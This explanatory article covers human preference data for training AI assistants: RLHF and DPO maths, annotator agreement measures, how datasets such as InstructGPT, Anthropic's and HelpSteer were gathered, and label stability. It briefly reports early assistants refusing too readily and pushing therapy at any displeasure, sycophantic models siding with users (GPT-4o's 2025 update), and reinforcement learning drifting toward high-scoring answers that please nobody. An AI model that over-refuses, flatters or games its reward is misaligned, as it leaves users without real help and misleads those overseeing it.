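# Human preference data for training AI assistants: label quality, the choice of annotators, and emotional conversations

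## What is preference data, and how does it shape an assistant?

Preference data is a record of people's judgements about an AI model's answers. For each prompt, it shows which of two or more answers a person judged better, or what score they gave each one. Developers of AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude use this data in the later stages of training. In the first stage, pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. The resulting system can continue almost any text, including false or cruel text. Preference data is one of the main tools developers have for turning that system into an assistant that answers the question and responds decently to a person who is upset. The people who make the judgements are annotators (companies also call them labellers, raters or data workers), and the assistant can learn their blind spots as well as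 their good sense.

AI researcher Nathan Lambert's course lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* gives a small example. A user asks for the capital of France. Answer A is "Paris". Answer B also names Paris, and adds that it has been the capital since 987 and is home to the Eiffel Tower. An annotator picks B. The dataset records the prompt, both answers and the annotator's choice. It usually doesn't record the annotator's reasons or whether anyone checked the date.

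Annotators often do more than choose between answers. In Anthropic's early work, they marked on an eight-point scale how strongly they preferred one answer. But as Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook, the developers reduced these ratings to a win or loss before training on them. Developers ask for comparisons because judging answers is easier than writing them. For example, many people who can't write a good poem can say which of two poems they prefer.

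### From a label to a trained assistant

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is still the standard example of what happens next, because *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps and gives the numbers. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote answers to some 13,000 prompts, and trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Annotators then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of 33,000 prompts from best to worst. Ranking four answers yields six pairs and ranking nine yields 36, so each task produced many comparisons.

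The team trained a reward model on those pairs. A reward model is a version of the language model with its last layer changed so that it takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, which should be higher for answers that annotators would prefer. In the final step, the assistant wrote answers to 31,000 prompts without human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. No annotator looks at the answers during the final step, so any errors in the reward model's predictions of what annotators prefer carry over to the assistant.

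A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects the choices to the scores. Write r(A) for the reward model's score of answer A. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A and B have equal scores, the formula predicts that annotators choose A 50% of the time. If A scores 1 point higher than B, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that they choose A about 73% of the time. A gap of 2 points gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the prediction, and a score of 4.2 has no meaning on its own.

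In training, the developers know which answer each annotator chose, and they use the formula to search for scores that make those choices probable. Each pair adds a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the actual choice. With a gap of 1 between the scores, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator picked the higher-scoring answer and 1.31 if the annotator picked the other. If 73 of 100 annotators prefer B to A, the best-fitting scores put B about 1 point above A. The formula has only one scale of quality and treats everything else as noise, so the gap is the same whether all 100 annotators lean mildly towards B or 27 of them firmly want A.

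The InstructGPT reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by annotators whose labels they were trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other annotators. Two annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the models predicted a person's choice about as well as another person would have. Judges preferred the answers of a version of the resulting assistant with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the method had fitted the model to a specific group, mostly their own annotators and researchers, and not to human values in general.

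Left unchecked, the reinforcement-learning step tends to go wrong. A reward model is accurate only for answers that resemble its training examples, and an assistant under pressure to raise one number can drift towards strange answers that score well and please nobody. Developers therefore charge a price for drifting. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal as maximising

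average reward − β × KL(assistant ‖ starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the assistant's probabilities for its answers have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the price.

"Direct Preference Optimization" introduced a shortcut to this goal, called direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. The best possible assistant for the goal has a known mathematical form, and the equation can be rearranged to give the reward in terms of the assistant. An answer's reward equals β times the logarithm of a ratio (the answer's probability under the assistant, divided by its probability under the starting model) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only differences between rewards, so the prompt term cancels, leaving a penalty that developers can compute directly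 from preference pairs.

Suppose training has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one, quadrupling the ratio between them. With β at 1, the implied reward gap is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39, and the formula gives the annotator's choice a probability of 80%. With β at 0.1, the gap is only 0.14 and the probability 53%, so much of the penalty remains and training keeps pushing the two answers apart. Rafailov and colleagues tested the method on models of up to 6 billion parameters, small by current standards, and found it at least as effective as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising text and handling single-turn dialogue. For label quality, the two methods differ less than they seem to, because DPO, as *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) sets out, drops the reward model and the reinforcement learning but keeps the human rankings.

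### A better answer can still be wrong

The chosen answer is judged better only than the answers it was compared with, and all of them may be wrong. Lambert points out that a model can still learn something from a careful label in that case. For example, two answers might both state the wrong dose of a medicine, but only one tells the user to ask a pharmacist. The annotator is right to prefer that one, but the dataset then marks an answer with the wrong dose as preferred.

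This does less damage when training uses only the difference between the two answers, but training often uses more than that. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) followed a common method, first training their models to imitate the chosen answers and then running DPO on the pairs. The imitation step ignores the rejected answer and trains the model to copy all of the chosen one, including the wrong dose.

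### Measuring agreement between annotators

If labels steer the assistant this closely, it matters whether a second annotator would have given the same ones. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two annotators gave the same label. Its weakness is that people who label at random also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

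Kappa is 0 when annotators agree only as often as expected by chance, and 1 when they agree perfectly. If two annotators each choose the first answer half the time, they would agree on half the items by chance. If they actually agree on 70%, kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.4, which means their agreement is 40% of the way from chance to perfect.

A negative kappa means that the annotators agree less often than chance predicts. This can happen even when their percentage agreement is high. Suppose two annotators each flag 10 of 100 answers as harmful, but never the same ones. They agree only on the 80 answers that neither flagged. Chance would give agreement on 82 (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about −0.11. In a small sample, a slightly negative kappa may be due to chance. A strongly negative one suggests that the annotators are applying opposed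 standards or that someone has read the scale backwards.

Banerjee and colleagues report both percentage agreement and kappa, and a pair of judges can score higher than another pair on one measure but lower on the other. Two of the researchers labelled 50 comparisons of general helpfulness and agreed on 80% of them, for a kappa of 0.58. On 50 summaries they agreed on 60%, for a kappa of 0.21. Two AI judges agreed on more of the helpfulness comparisons than the researchers did, 84%, but had a lower kappa of 0.44. Older papers tend to give only the percentage. If chance agreement was 50%, the 72.6% among InstructGPT's annotators corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45, and the 63% that Banerjee and colleagues cite for Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness data corresponds to about 0.26.

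Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of annotators, works even when some of them skipped items, and can give small disagreements less weight than large ones. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. The version for numerical scores squares the differences, so on a five-point scale a 4 against a 5 counts as 1, and a 1 against a 5 counts as 16.

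The intraclass correlation (ICC) is also for numerical scores. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between items, rather than from differences between annotators or random error. If the items account for 3 units of variance and everything else for 1, the ICC is 0.75. Some versions of the ICC describe the scores of a single annotator, and others describe the average of several annotators' scores. The same scores can give an ICC of 0.4 for a single annotator and 0.67 for the average of three, so a reader who confuses the two can be badly misled. Negative values of alpha, like those of kappa, mean that annotators disagree more than they would by chance. An ICC estimate is negative when scores for the same item differ more than expected, given how much scores differ between items.

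These agreement statistics don't show whether a label is right, since two annotators can make the same mistake. They also provide little evidence about whether a label records a settled preference, which *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) disputes. They are still the minimum a paper should report, but they are often missing. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers in which most methods sections reported no agreement figure.

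### Why developers still ask people

A program can judge some answers without an annotator. It can check the solution to a maths problem, run code against tests, or confirm that a reply is entirely in lower case when the user asked for that. Developers can build preference pairs from these checks or use the results directly as a reward. But no program can check which explanation is clearer or which tone is kinder. Lambert says in the lecture that developers turn to preferences when there is no right answer. Conversations with distressed people are largely of this kind.

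The other alternative is AI feedback, in which a model supplies the preference labels. The case for replacing people this way is much stronger than it used to be. Banerjee and colleagues compared human and synthetic data at equal cost, estimating $1.30 for a human-labelled example and one to two cents for a synthetic one, including both conversation and label. They trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each kind. At every matched budget up to $1,000, the synthetic data did as well as the human data or better. On helpfulness, models trained on synthetic data made most of their gains within the first few hundred dollars, then levelled off. Models trained on the best human dataset kept improving, but only two of the three overtook the synthetic peak, and only at $13,000. On summarisation, models trained on human data never caught up with those trained on synthetic data.

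That result matters to anyone about to commission labels on a small budget, but it is weaker evidence that human judgement has become unnecessary. An AI judge measured quality, and the researchers checked its verdicts against those of two of their own team on only 50 comparisons per task. With so few items, an agreement rate of 80% has a margin of error of roughly 11 points either way. The AI judge may also favour the same kinds of answers as the AI that made the training labels. The synthetic data differed from the human data in its prompts and answers as well as its labels, so the experiment cannot isolate what the annotators contributed. Neither task involved a person in distress. People are also still needed to write the rubric that a labelling model applies and to check its labels against human ones.

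### What developers disclose about the human share

The developers of the leading commercial assistants have not made public what proportion of their preference data comes from people. In a textbook covering the field as of 2026, Lambert describes the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models as unknown.

Company documents from 2026 support his claim. In its July system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic states that it engages crowd workers for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. The card's description of the training data and crowd workers doesn't give the number of workers or labels, or the share of the data that came from humans. Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act now also requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on an official template. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026)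 for the same model lists preference data used during reinforcement learning, chats from users who press a feedback button or otherwise allow their data to be used, and synthetic data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists data from vendors and experienced professionals, user interactions, and synthetic data from earlier GPT models, but doesn't mention preference data. Neither company gives the human share, and the template has no field for it. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, an assessment of 80 such summaries, found that vague and incomplete information was a general problem.

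People still rate AI assistants' replies, according to press reports. Point.md's *OpenAI angajează contractori pentru a citi conversațiile reale ale utilizatorilor ChatGPT*, a Romanian-language article relaying an investigation by 404 Media, describes hundreds of contractors who rate ChatGPT's replies in real conversations, partly to train it not to be too agreeable. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that people also review its users' conversations if the users have opted in.

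Developers of open models disclose more. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), from the chip maker NVIDIA, used 82,000 pairs to train its reward model. About 50,000 of them came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two public datasets with human labels. NVIDIA used HelpSteer3 again for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), together with votes from the public comparison site Arena and a synthetic safety set, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used the same mixture. *Rufus-Air* (2026) collected no new labels for its RLHF stage. It used prompts from Anthropic's 2022 dataset without the accompanying human choices, and an existing open reward model scored the answers.

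## How is a preference dataset gathered?

The 2022 Anthropic dataset that the Rufus-Air team reused is still one of the easiest to follow from start to finish. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe almost every step, including some that went badly. They hired annotators through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and the freelancing site Upwork. About 30 annotators did the high-priority work. Later projects follow much the same steps but make different choices.

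### From the first prompt to retraining

Gathering a preference dataset starts with prompts. Anthropic's annotators wrote their own, by asking the model in a chat for help with any task that involved only text. Of the 33,207 prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model, OpenAI took 26,584 from customers, and annotators wrote the rest. OpenAI removed personal information and near-duplicates, and took at most 200 prompts from any one customer. Customers' prompts show what people want from the product, but a company needs customers before it can collect them. OpenAI's annotators had to write the earliest prompts because few people were giving GPT-3 instructions at the time. A team without a product can use existing prompts. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) took its prompts from ShareGPT and WildChat, two public collections of conversations with ChatGPT.

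For each message, Anthropic's annotators saw two answers, usually from models with 52 billion parameters. The first model had only basic training as an assistant. Later the team had it write a batch of candidates, most often 16, and used an early reward model to pick the best. In the last phase, the answers came from models that had already been through RLHF. Two answers from one model can be nearly identical, which leaves the annotator little to judge. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta took the answers from two variants of the model and varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of words is.

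Anthropic gave annotators little instruction and mostly let them decide what "helpful" meant. It told them that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. The more advanced instructions said that a helpful reply might show empathy and understanding if the annotator described a difficult personal situation, but should be concise if the request was practical.

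OpenAI wrote longer instructions for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in most cases when evaluating the finished model. During evaluation, annotators were still to prefer an answer that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful, except in high-stakes areas such as therapy and medical advice.

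The annotator then chooses one of the answers. In Anthropic's interface, the conversation continued from the chosen answer, and a typical conversation produced about four comparisons. Anthropic left out pairs where the annotator expressed only the weakest preference. For a while, some annotators could also rewrite an answer, and the dataset recorded the rewrite as better than the original. Meta also had annotators edit answers for *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and some prompts in its data have three ranked answers, with the edited one at the top.

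For its harmlessness data, Anthropic asked annotators to provoke bad behaviour and pick the more harmful of two answers, and the conversation continued from that answer. This helped find weaknesses but was a poor way to teach the model what to do instead. After the first turn, the data contained almost no thoughtful replies to harmful requests, and the model could easily score well by refusing. Some early versions of the assistant recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attribute this to too much optimisation for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, and they partly fixed it by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. They advise other teams to ask annotators for the better answer instead.

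### Checking the labels

Researchers usually check annotators by including items they have already labelled themselves ("gold" labels) and by giving some items to several people. Neither method worked well for Anthropic. When annotators reviewed each other's conversations, those who raised difficult subjects got lower agreement scores because the answers were harder to tell apart. The models also kept changing. Anthropic instead spot-checked the annotators' writing, assuming that people who wrote interesting messages would also judge answers well. This assumption was not tested much. The low 63% agreement mentioned earlier was between these annotators and Anthropic's researchers, on about 320 examples.

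The right check also depends on the annotators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* points out that gold labels test whether annotators reproduce the designers' judgement. Agreement between annotators suggests that they are following a common standard. Neither is a fair test of annotators whose job is to represent a varied public.

To check the labels in HelpSteer3-Preference, NVIDIA had three to five people judge each pair on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better) and explain their score in a sentence or two. The team kept the three scores that agreed most and dropped the pair if those were more than 2 apart. Otherwise, it averaged the three scores and rounded the result. Suppose five annotators give +2, +2, +1, −1 and −3. The three closest scores average 1.67, which rounds to +2. The final label clearly favors the second answer, although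 two of the five people preferred the first.

Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for this dataset, far higher than in most preference research, and attribute this partly to the filtering. Because the kappa covers only the labels that survived filtering, it is a poor guide to how often annotators originally disagreed and is not comparable to an unfiltered figure such as InstructGPT's 72.6%.

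### Why the answers should be fresh

Labels usually arrive in batches. In the last phase of data collection, Anthropic updated its models roughly once a week for about five weeks and gave the new versions to annotators. Meta also collected labels weekly, and held back 1,000 comparisons from each batch as a test set. For Llama 3, Meta made the prompts harder as the model improved.

Retraining is needed because preference data goes out of date. Suppose an early model misspells words, while its successor spells perfectly but pads its answers. Labels on the early model's answers train the reward model to favor good spelling but provide little information about padding, which is now the fault that matters. Data on answers from the model being trained, or from a closely related one, is called on-policy data.

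Anthropic tested the value of fresh comparisons, meaning those collected from updated models. The team built two sets of about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons each. One used only answers from the earliest model, and the other took about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three phases. The team trained a reward model and an assistant on each set with identical settings, and annotators clearly preferred the assistant from the mixed set. The sets were the same size, so the benefit can't have come from more data, but freshness may not explain all of it. The later answers were also better and more varied, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators probably improved during the project.

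Fresh answers have a drawback too, because good answers are harder to tell apart. Anthropic's final reward model predicted annotators' choices 74% of the time on the earliest data, 70% on the middle phase and 67% on the last.

*Llama 2* reports that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when the assistant's answers change, so Meta gathered new labels before each round of tuning. It also kept older public datasets, saw no harm from them, and thought they might help the reward model generalise. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats on-policy data (labels on answers from the model being trained) as essential, but admits that the need for it isn't well documented. Anyone who downloads a public dataset instead gives up the advantage of on-policy data. The answers in HelpSteer3-Preference, for example, came from 17 models that were popular in August 2024.

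### A six-week contract

Many developers buy labels from a vendor such as Scale AI. Lambert reports that vendors can organise only so many people, so they favour customers who are famous or have big budgets. They often discount the first batches to keep a team buying. Some have failed to deliver what they promised until the customer threatened legal or financial action. Contracts often forbid the buyer from publishing the data, which helps to explain why so few human preference datasets are public.

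Lambert gives the example of a contract he considers small, in which a developer pays about $500,000 for weekly deliveries over six weeks. Before it starts, the two sides agree on detailed instructions, including rules for awkward cases. The first weeks are largely for calibration, as the developer checks the data and corrects misunderstandings. Lambert expects teams to discard a larger share of these early batches than of later ones. If the developer paid the same amount each week and discarded half of the first two batches, it would spend about $83,000 on labels it never used for training.

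The data should be visibly improving the model by week four or five, but only if the developer can train on each batch as it arrives and send back useful corrections. A team that isn't ready can't simply ask the vendor to wait, because vendors book their annotators weeks or months ahead. The team may then pay for labels on answers from a model it doesn't trust. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that they never used in a final model.

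### Ranking, rating and ties

Annotators can either rank several answers to a prompt or choose between two. Ranking is efficient because one ranking yields many pairs. But those pairs overlap heavily, and when OpenAI shuffled them together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. OpenAI solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. Meta preferred two-way choices because they let it cover more varied prompts.

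Ratings hold more information than rankings. A developer can turn ratings into rankings but not the reverse, and ratings show whether the winner was excellent or merely less bad. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had people rate answers with a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but hid it so that people wouldn't anchor on their earlier numbers. Ratings take more effort and are noisier, and one person's 70 may be another's 50. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites earlier work suggesting that two-way choices favour assertive answers.

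Annotators can also rate how much better one answer is than the other. A five-point scale lets them call a tie, but Anthropic's eight-point scale has no midpoint, so they must favor one answer. When annotators are forced to choose, some of their choices are guesses. Meta's reward model predicted its annotators' choices 80.7% of the time when they said one answer was significantly more helpful, but only 54.7% of the time when they marked the difference as negligible or said they were unsure, which is barely better than chance.

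Allowing ties records annotators' judgements more accurately, but developers tend to discard the ties they have paid for. OpenAI encouraged annotators to mark ties and then dropped them from training. NVIDIA's six-level scale had no tie option, but averaging the ratings produced some ties, which NVIDIA also left out of its reward-model training.

Finer scales are worth more if training uses them, and Anthropic's training didn't. Meta put the strength of each preference into the reward model's penalty by adding a margin, so the formula becomes

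penalty = −log(1 / (1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m))))

where m is larger for stronger preferences. With a margin of 1, a score gap of 1 in the right direction costs 0.69 instead of 0.31, so training keeps pushing until the scores are further apart. Meta found that this made the helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on answers that differed clearly.

Annotators may interpret preference strength differently. In HelpSteer3-Preference, scores from Scale AI's annotators cluster around −2 and +2, while scores from annotators at Translated, the vendor for the multilingual part, cluster near the middle. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained annotators differently, but the multilingual prompts may also have been easier. A later section covers whether finer scales change the trained model.

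### How many turns, and who judges?

Single-turn data is cheaper to collect and easier to control, but many failures appear only later in a conversation. An assistant might respond well to a person's first message about a breakup and then agree with each angrier message that follows. Collecting a label at every turn catches more of these failures, but it requires keeping a model running while the annotator chats. One long conversation can also supply many related training examples, which may bias the model towards whatever that annotator liked.

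In PRISM, people rated up to four answers from different models to their first message, then continued with the model they rated highest and rated two of its answers at each later turn. Those later answers were more alike, and their scores were closer together. NVIDIA collected labels only on the last reply of existing conversations. To avoid using ChatGPT's text, it had other models rewrite the assistant's earlier replies. Annotators therefore saw real users' follow-up messages after replies those users had never read, and some of the messages probably don't quite match the replies before them.

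It is harder to decide whether the person who wrote the prompt should also judge the answers. The writer knows what the prompt meant, whereas InstructGPT's annotators mostly judged other people's prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they may have misread what the customer wanted. But a writer may also reward agreement. Someone who has just typed an angry account of a fight with her sister may prefer the answer that takes her side. Lambert, inspired by the AI researcher John Schulman, raises the idea of having a different person judge to reduce sycophancy. This isn't really practical in a live conversation, since someone has to pick an answer before the next message. For emotional conversations, a reasonable compromise might be to let the writer choose during the chat and have someone else label the finished transcript, though that means paying two people.

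### Six collections compared

The table below covers three older collections and three from 2024 and 2025. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) is the smaller predecessor of HelpSteer3-Preference.

| Collection | Annotators | Scale | Size | What was released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022), Ouyang and colleagues | About 40 | Ranking of 4–9 answers, ties allowed, plus 1–7 ratings | 33,207 training prompts | Instructions and model samples |
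| Anthropic helpful and harmless (2022), Bai and colleagues | About 30 regulars, plus a second group | Two answers, eight points, no tie | About 162,000 comparisons | Comparisons |
| *Llama 2* (2023) | Number not disclosed | Two answers, four strengths, no tie | 1,418,091 comparisons | The models, not the comparisons |
| PRISM (2024), Kirk and colleagues | 1,500 | Hidden 1–100 slider | 68,371 rated answers in 8,011 conversations | Conversations, ratings and participant profiles |
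| *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) | 3–5 per pair | Strength of preference between two answers | 9,125 pairs | Comparisons |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025), Wang and colleagues | Over 6,400, with 3–5 per pair | Two answers, six levels, no tie | 40,476 pairs | Comparisons, under an open licence |

The dataset sizes aren't directly comparable. Each InstructGPT prompt produced at least six pairs, so its 33,207 prompts yielded about 200,000 comparisons or more before OpenAI removed ties. HelpSteer3-Preference is much smaller than Llama 2's dataset, but its 40,476 pairs are based on at least 121,000 individual judgements.

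Readers also can't tell from a dataset's size whose judgements it contains. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' documents, found no information on the number or demographics of Llama 2's annotators, and none in Meta's follow-up work. PRISM, by contrast, links every rating to a pseudonymous profile of the person who gave it. Its participants were paid £9 an hour, chose most of the value-laden topics themselves, and got no guidelines on what a good answer was. Researchers are still using the data, for example in *PRISM-X* (2026), which studies assistants personalised to individual users. But PRISM's models had to keep their answers to 50 words or fewer, so the dataset is a poor guide to how people judge long replies.

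Most large public datasets include only one label per item, as Xu and colleagues complain, so outsiders can't tell a unanimous choice from a split one. NVIDIA originally released only average scores for its HelpSteer2 dataset and later added the individual annotations.

The HelpSteer datasets still seem to be the largest recent releases of human preference data. Lambert describes them that way as of 2026, and says that no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

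### Feedback from users

Companies with a popular product can also collect preferences from its users. The most common method is to put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. Some companies occasionally show users two answers side by side and ask which is better. The public site Arena does this routinely and lets visitors declare a tie. Companies may train on the results or use them only to compare models.

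This feedback has advantages over paid annotation. Users have real problems and know what they were asking for, and each label costs almost nothing. Users can also judge things an annotator can't, such as whether the advice worked, provided they come back to report it.

User feedback also has drawbacks, because users have no instructions or training and usually nobody else labels the same answer. A thumbs-down might mean that the answer was wrong, slow, or not what the user wanted to hear. People who press the button may also differ from those who don't. Side-by-side comparisons are noisy too. Lambert gives an example from ChatGPT in which the two answers he had to choose between were very close in content.

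A thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to a single answer, so it doesn't produce a preference pair. Developers can train on these labels with a method designed for them, such as Kahneman–Tversky Optimisation, or use them as one reward signal among several. OpenAI did the latter in its April 2025 GPT-4o update, which turned out to be sycophantic. Distressed users are especially poorly placed to give this feedback, because the reply that feels best in the moment may not be the one that helps.

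### Sharing the work with a model

Paid labels are expensive and user feedback is noisy, so many teams have a model do some of the labelling. In one approach, people set the standard and a model applies it. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the labelling models received essentially the same guidelines as the human annotators, along with up to eight labelled pairs from a trusted "gold" set and notes on each new pair, such as the type of task and how controversial it was. This method extends people's judgement to far more pairs, but it also spreads any mistakes in the guidelines or examples.

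People can also check a sample of the labels a model produces. In *TaP* (2025), which presents a method for generating preference data automatically, annotators judged 300 pairs that models had already labelled. The annotators agreed with each other on nearly 80% of pairs and with the models on about 80% to 90%. The models agreed with one another on over 90%. *TaP* concludes that the models' labels reliably reflect human preferences, but 300 pairs with no correction for chance agreement are limited evidence for that.

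A more selective approach is to send people only the pairs where their judgement is likely to matter. One rule is to have several models label every pair and pass on those they disagree about. Judging by TaP's numbers, this rule could miss pairs that a person should check. Suppose two models agree on 90% of pairs and an annotator agrees with the first model on 80%. The annotator then differs from the first model on 20% of pairs, while the two models differ on only 10%. So on at least 10% of pairs, both models agree on an answer that the annotator would reject, and the rule would never send those pairs to a person. If the models both favour warm, agreeable replies, many of the missed pairs could be emotional conversations. A developer who uses this rule should also send people a random sample of the pairs on which the models agree.

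## Do annotators' labels record stable preferences?

Developers learn little from an annotator's choice between two answers if the annotator would choose differently next week. They seldom find out whether a choice is stable, because they usually ask each annotator about a pair only once. When two annotators disagree, developers can't tell why from the labels alone.

### Four causes of a bad or conflicting label

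Suppose a user writes that her brother hasn't spoken to her since their father's funeral. One answer comforts her, the other suggests how she might approach him, and two annotators disagree about which is better. One annotator may have clicked before reading to the end. The question they were asked may have been unclear, so that one took "helpful" to mean comforting and the other took it to mean practical. One may have had no settled view and formed one on the spot from whatever stood out, such as the opening sentence. Or the two may really disagree about what an assistant should do for a grieving person.

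The right response depends on the cause. A developer can screen out careless annotators and rewrite unclear questions. If people are forming their judgements only as they answer, the task may need redesigning, or the pair may not be worth labelling. But a real difference in values is information about the public, and a later section covers ways to keep it.

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political question at different times often gave answers that barely correlated. Researchers call an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question a non-attitude. The psychologist Paul Slovic later described constructed preferences, which people form from real considerations when asked. Wording, order and mood can change the answer because they affect which considerations come to mind.

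Ghafouri and colleagues apply both ideas to preference data. They accept that someone who picks answer A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be reasonable. They object to developers treating such labels in the same way as non-attitudes, which contain no information about anyone's values.

### What agreement rates can and can't show

Most major RLHF papers publish no agreement rate, and the rates given earlier, such as 63% for Anthropic's helpfulness data and about 73% for InstructGPT, mix all four causes. One way to separate them is to relabel old data and ask people for their reasons. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a 2024 audit of this kind in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*. Three members of their lab relabelled 160 comparisons from Anthropic's 2022 dataset, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. They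 could say that the originally chosen answer was better, the rejected one was better, both were good or both were bad.

In 25% of cases, a majority of the three RLHF researchers preferred the answer that Anthropic's crowd workers had rejected. In another 25%, a majority called both answers bad. With 160 items, each figure has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The researchers agreed with one another only moderately (Fleiss's kappa of 0.46), so their verdicts aren't definitive either, and their tastes may differ from those of the crowd workers.

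Only 2% of the disagreements among the team's own annotators came from plain mistakes. In one clear mistake elsewhere in the data, a user asked for date ideas other than board games, and the original annotator chose the answer that kept discussing board games. Far more of the disagreements came from different criteria (29%) or different thresholds for the same criterion (37%). For example, when a user wanted software to read books aloud, one answer asked about budget and format, while the other named a program straight away. An annotator who values precision would pick the first, and one who values speed would pick the second. Another 28% came from subjective requests, such as travel tips for a user whose tastes nobody knew.

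The "both are bad" cases show how a forced choice creates unreliable labels. In one, both answers helped a user plan a burglary. Anthropic's format offered no way to reject both, so Yeh and colleagues suspect that the original annotators chose at random or relied on trivial details. Adding a "both are bad" button would be an easy improvement, provided the developer uses the resulting labels in training.

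### Ratings or choices?

Many developers collect pairwise choices because they expect people to make them more easily and reliably than numerical ratings. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested this expectation in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, a paper from the CoMeDi workshop on disagreement in annotation. They recruited 33 students from a graduate computer science course to label 720 comparisons from the same Anthropic dataset. Each student rated individual answers from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose between the same answers in pairs, with "no preference" allowed. Two students labelled each item. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

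Agreement was about the same in the two formats. Weighted kappa was 0.48 for the single ratings and 0.43 for the pairwise scores, which included how much better the preferred answer was. When Dsouza and Kovatchev turned the ratings into simple preferences, two students agreed 54% of the time, compared with 59% for direct choices, and the kappas were 0.38 and 0.40. They found no evidence that pairwise data is better. They compared only agreement and didn't train a model on each kind of data, but their result weakens the usual reason for giving up the extra information in ratings.

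More troubling, the same student's ratings and choices implied the same preference only 60% of the time. Most of the mismatches were mild, in that the student preferred one answer in one format and called a tie in the other. About 12% were reversals, in which the student chose one answer but rated the other higher. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people can choose one option and put a higher number on the other.

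Most items that caused serious disagreement in one format did not cause it in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that difficulty depends more on the design of the task than on the item. That conclusion may be too strong, because with only two annotators per item, one careless click can make an easy item look ambiguous. The overlap would therefore be low even if some items really were harder than others.

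### Asking the same person again

A more direct test is to repeat the same question in the same format. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies how assistants should use what they remember about a user, had 10 participants repeat their comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. When they had first called an answer only slightly better, they preferred it again in 17 of 29 comparisons (59%). The sample is tiny, and some of the changes may have been to "about the same" rather than to the other answer. Even so, the result led the researchers to test their models only on pairs in which people had called one answer "much better".

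Annotators can be much more consistent than this on other tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated pairs of answers for form and meaning on a five-point scale, and later saw some pairs again in reverse order. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original, but the correlation between different annotators' ratings for meaning was only 0.45. When people agree with themselves but not with each other, a likely cause is that they understand the question differently or hold different standards, since careless or improvised ratings would usually change on repetition. However, these annotators weren't saying which answer they preferred, and a one-point margin is generous on a five-point scale.

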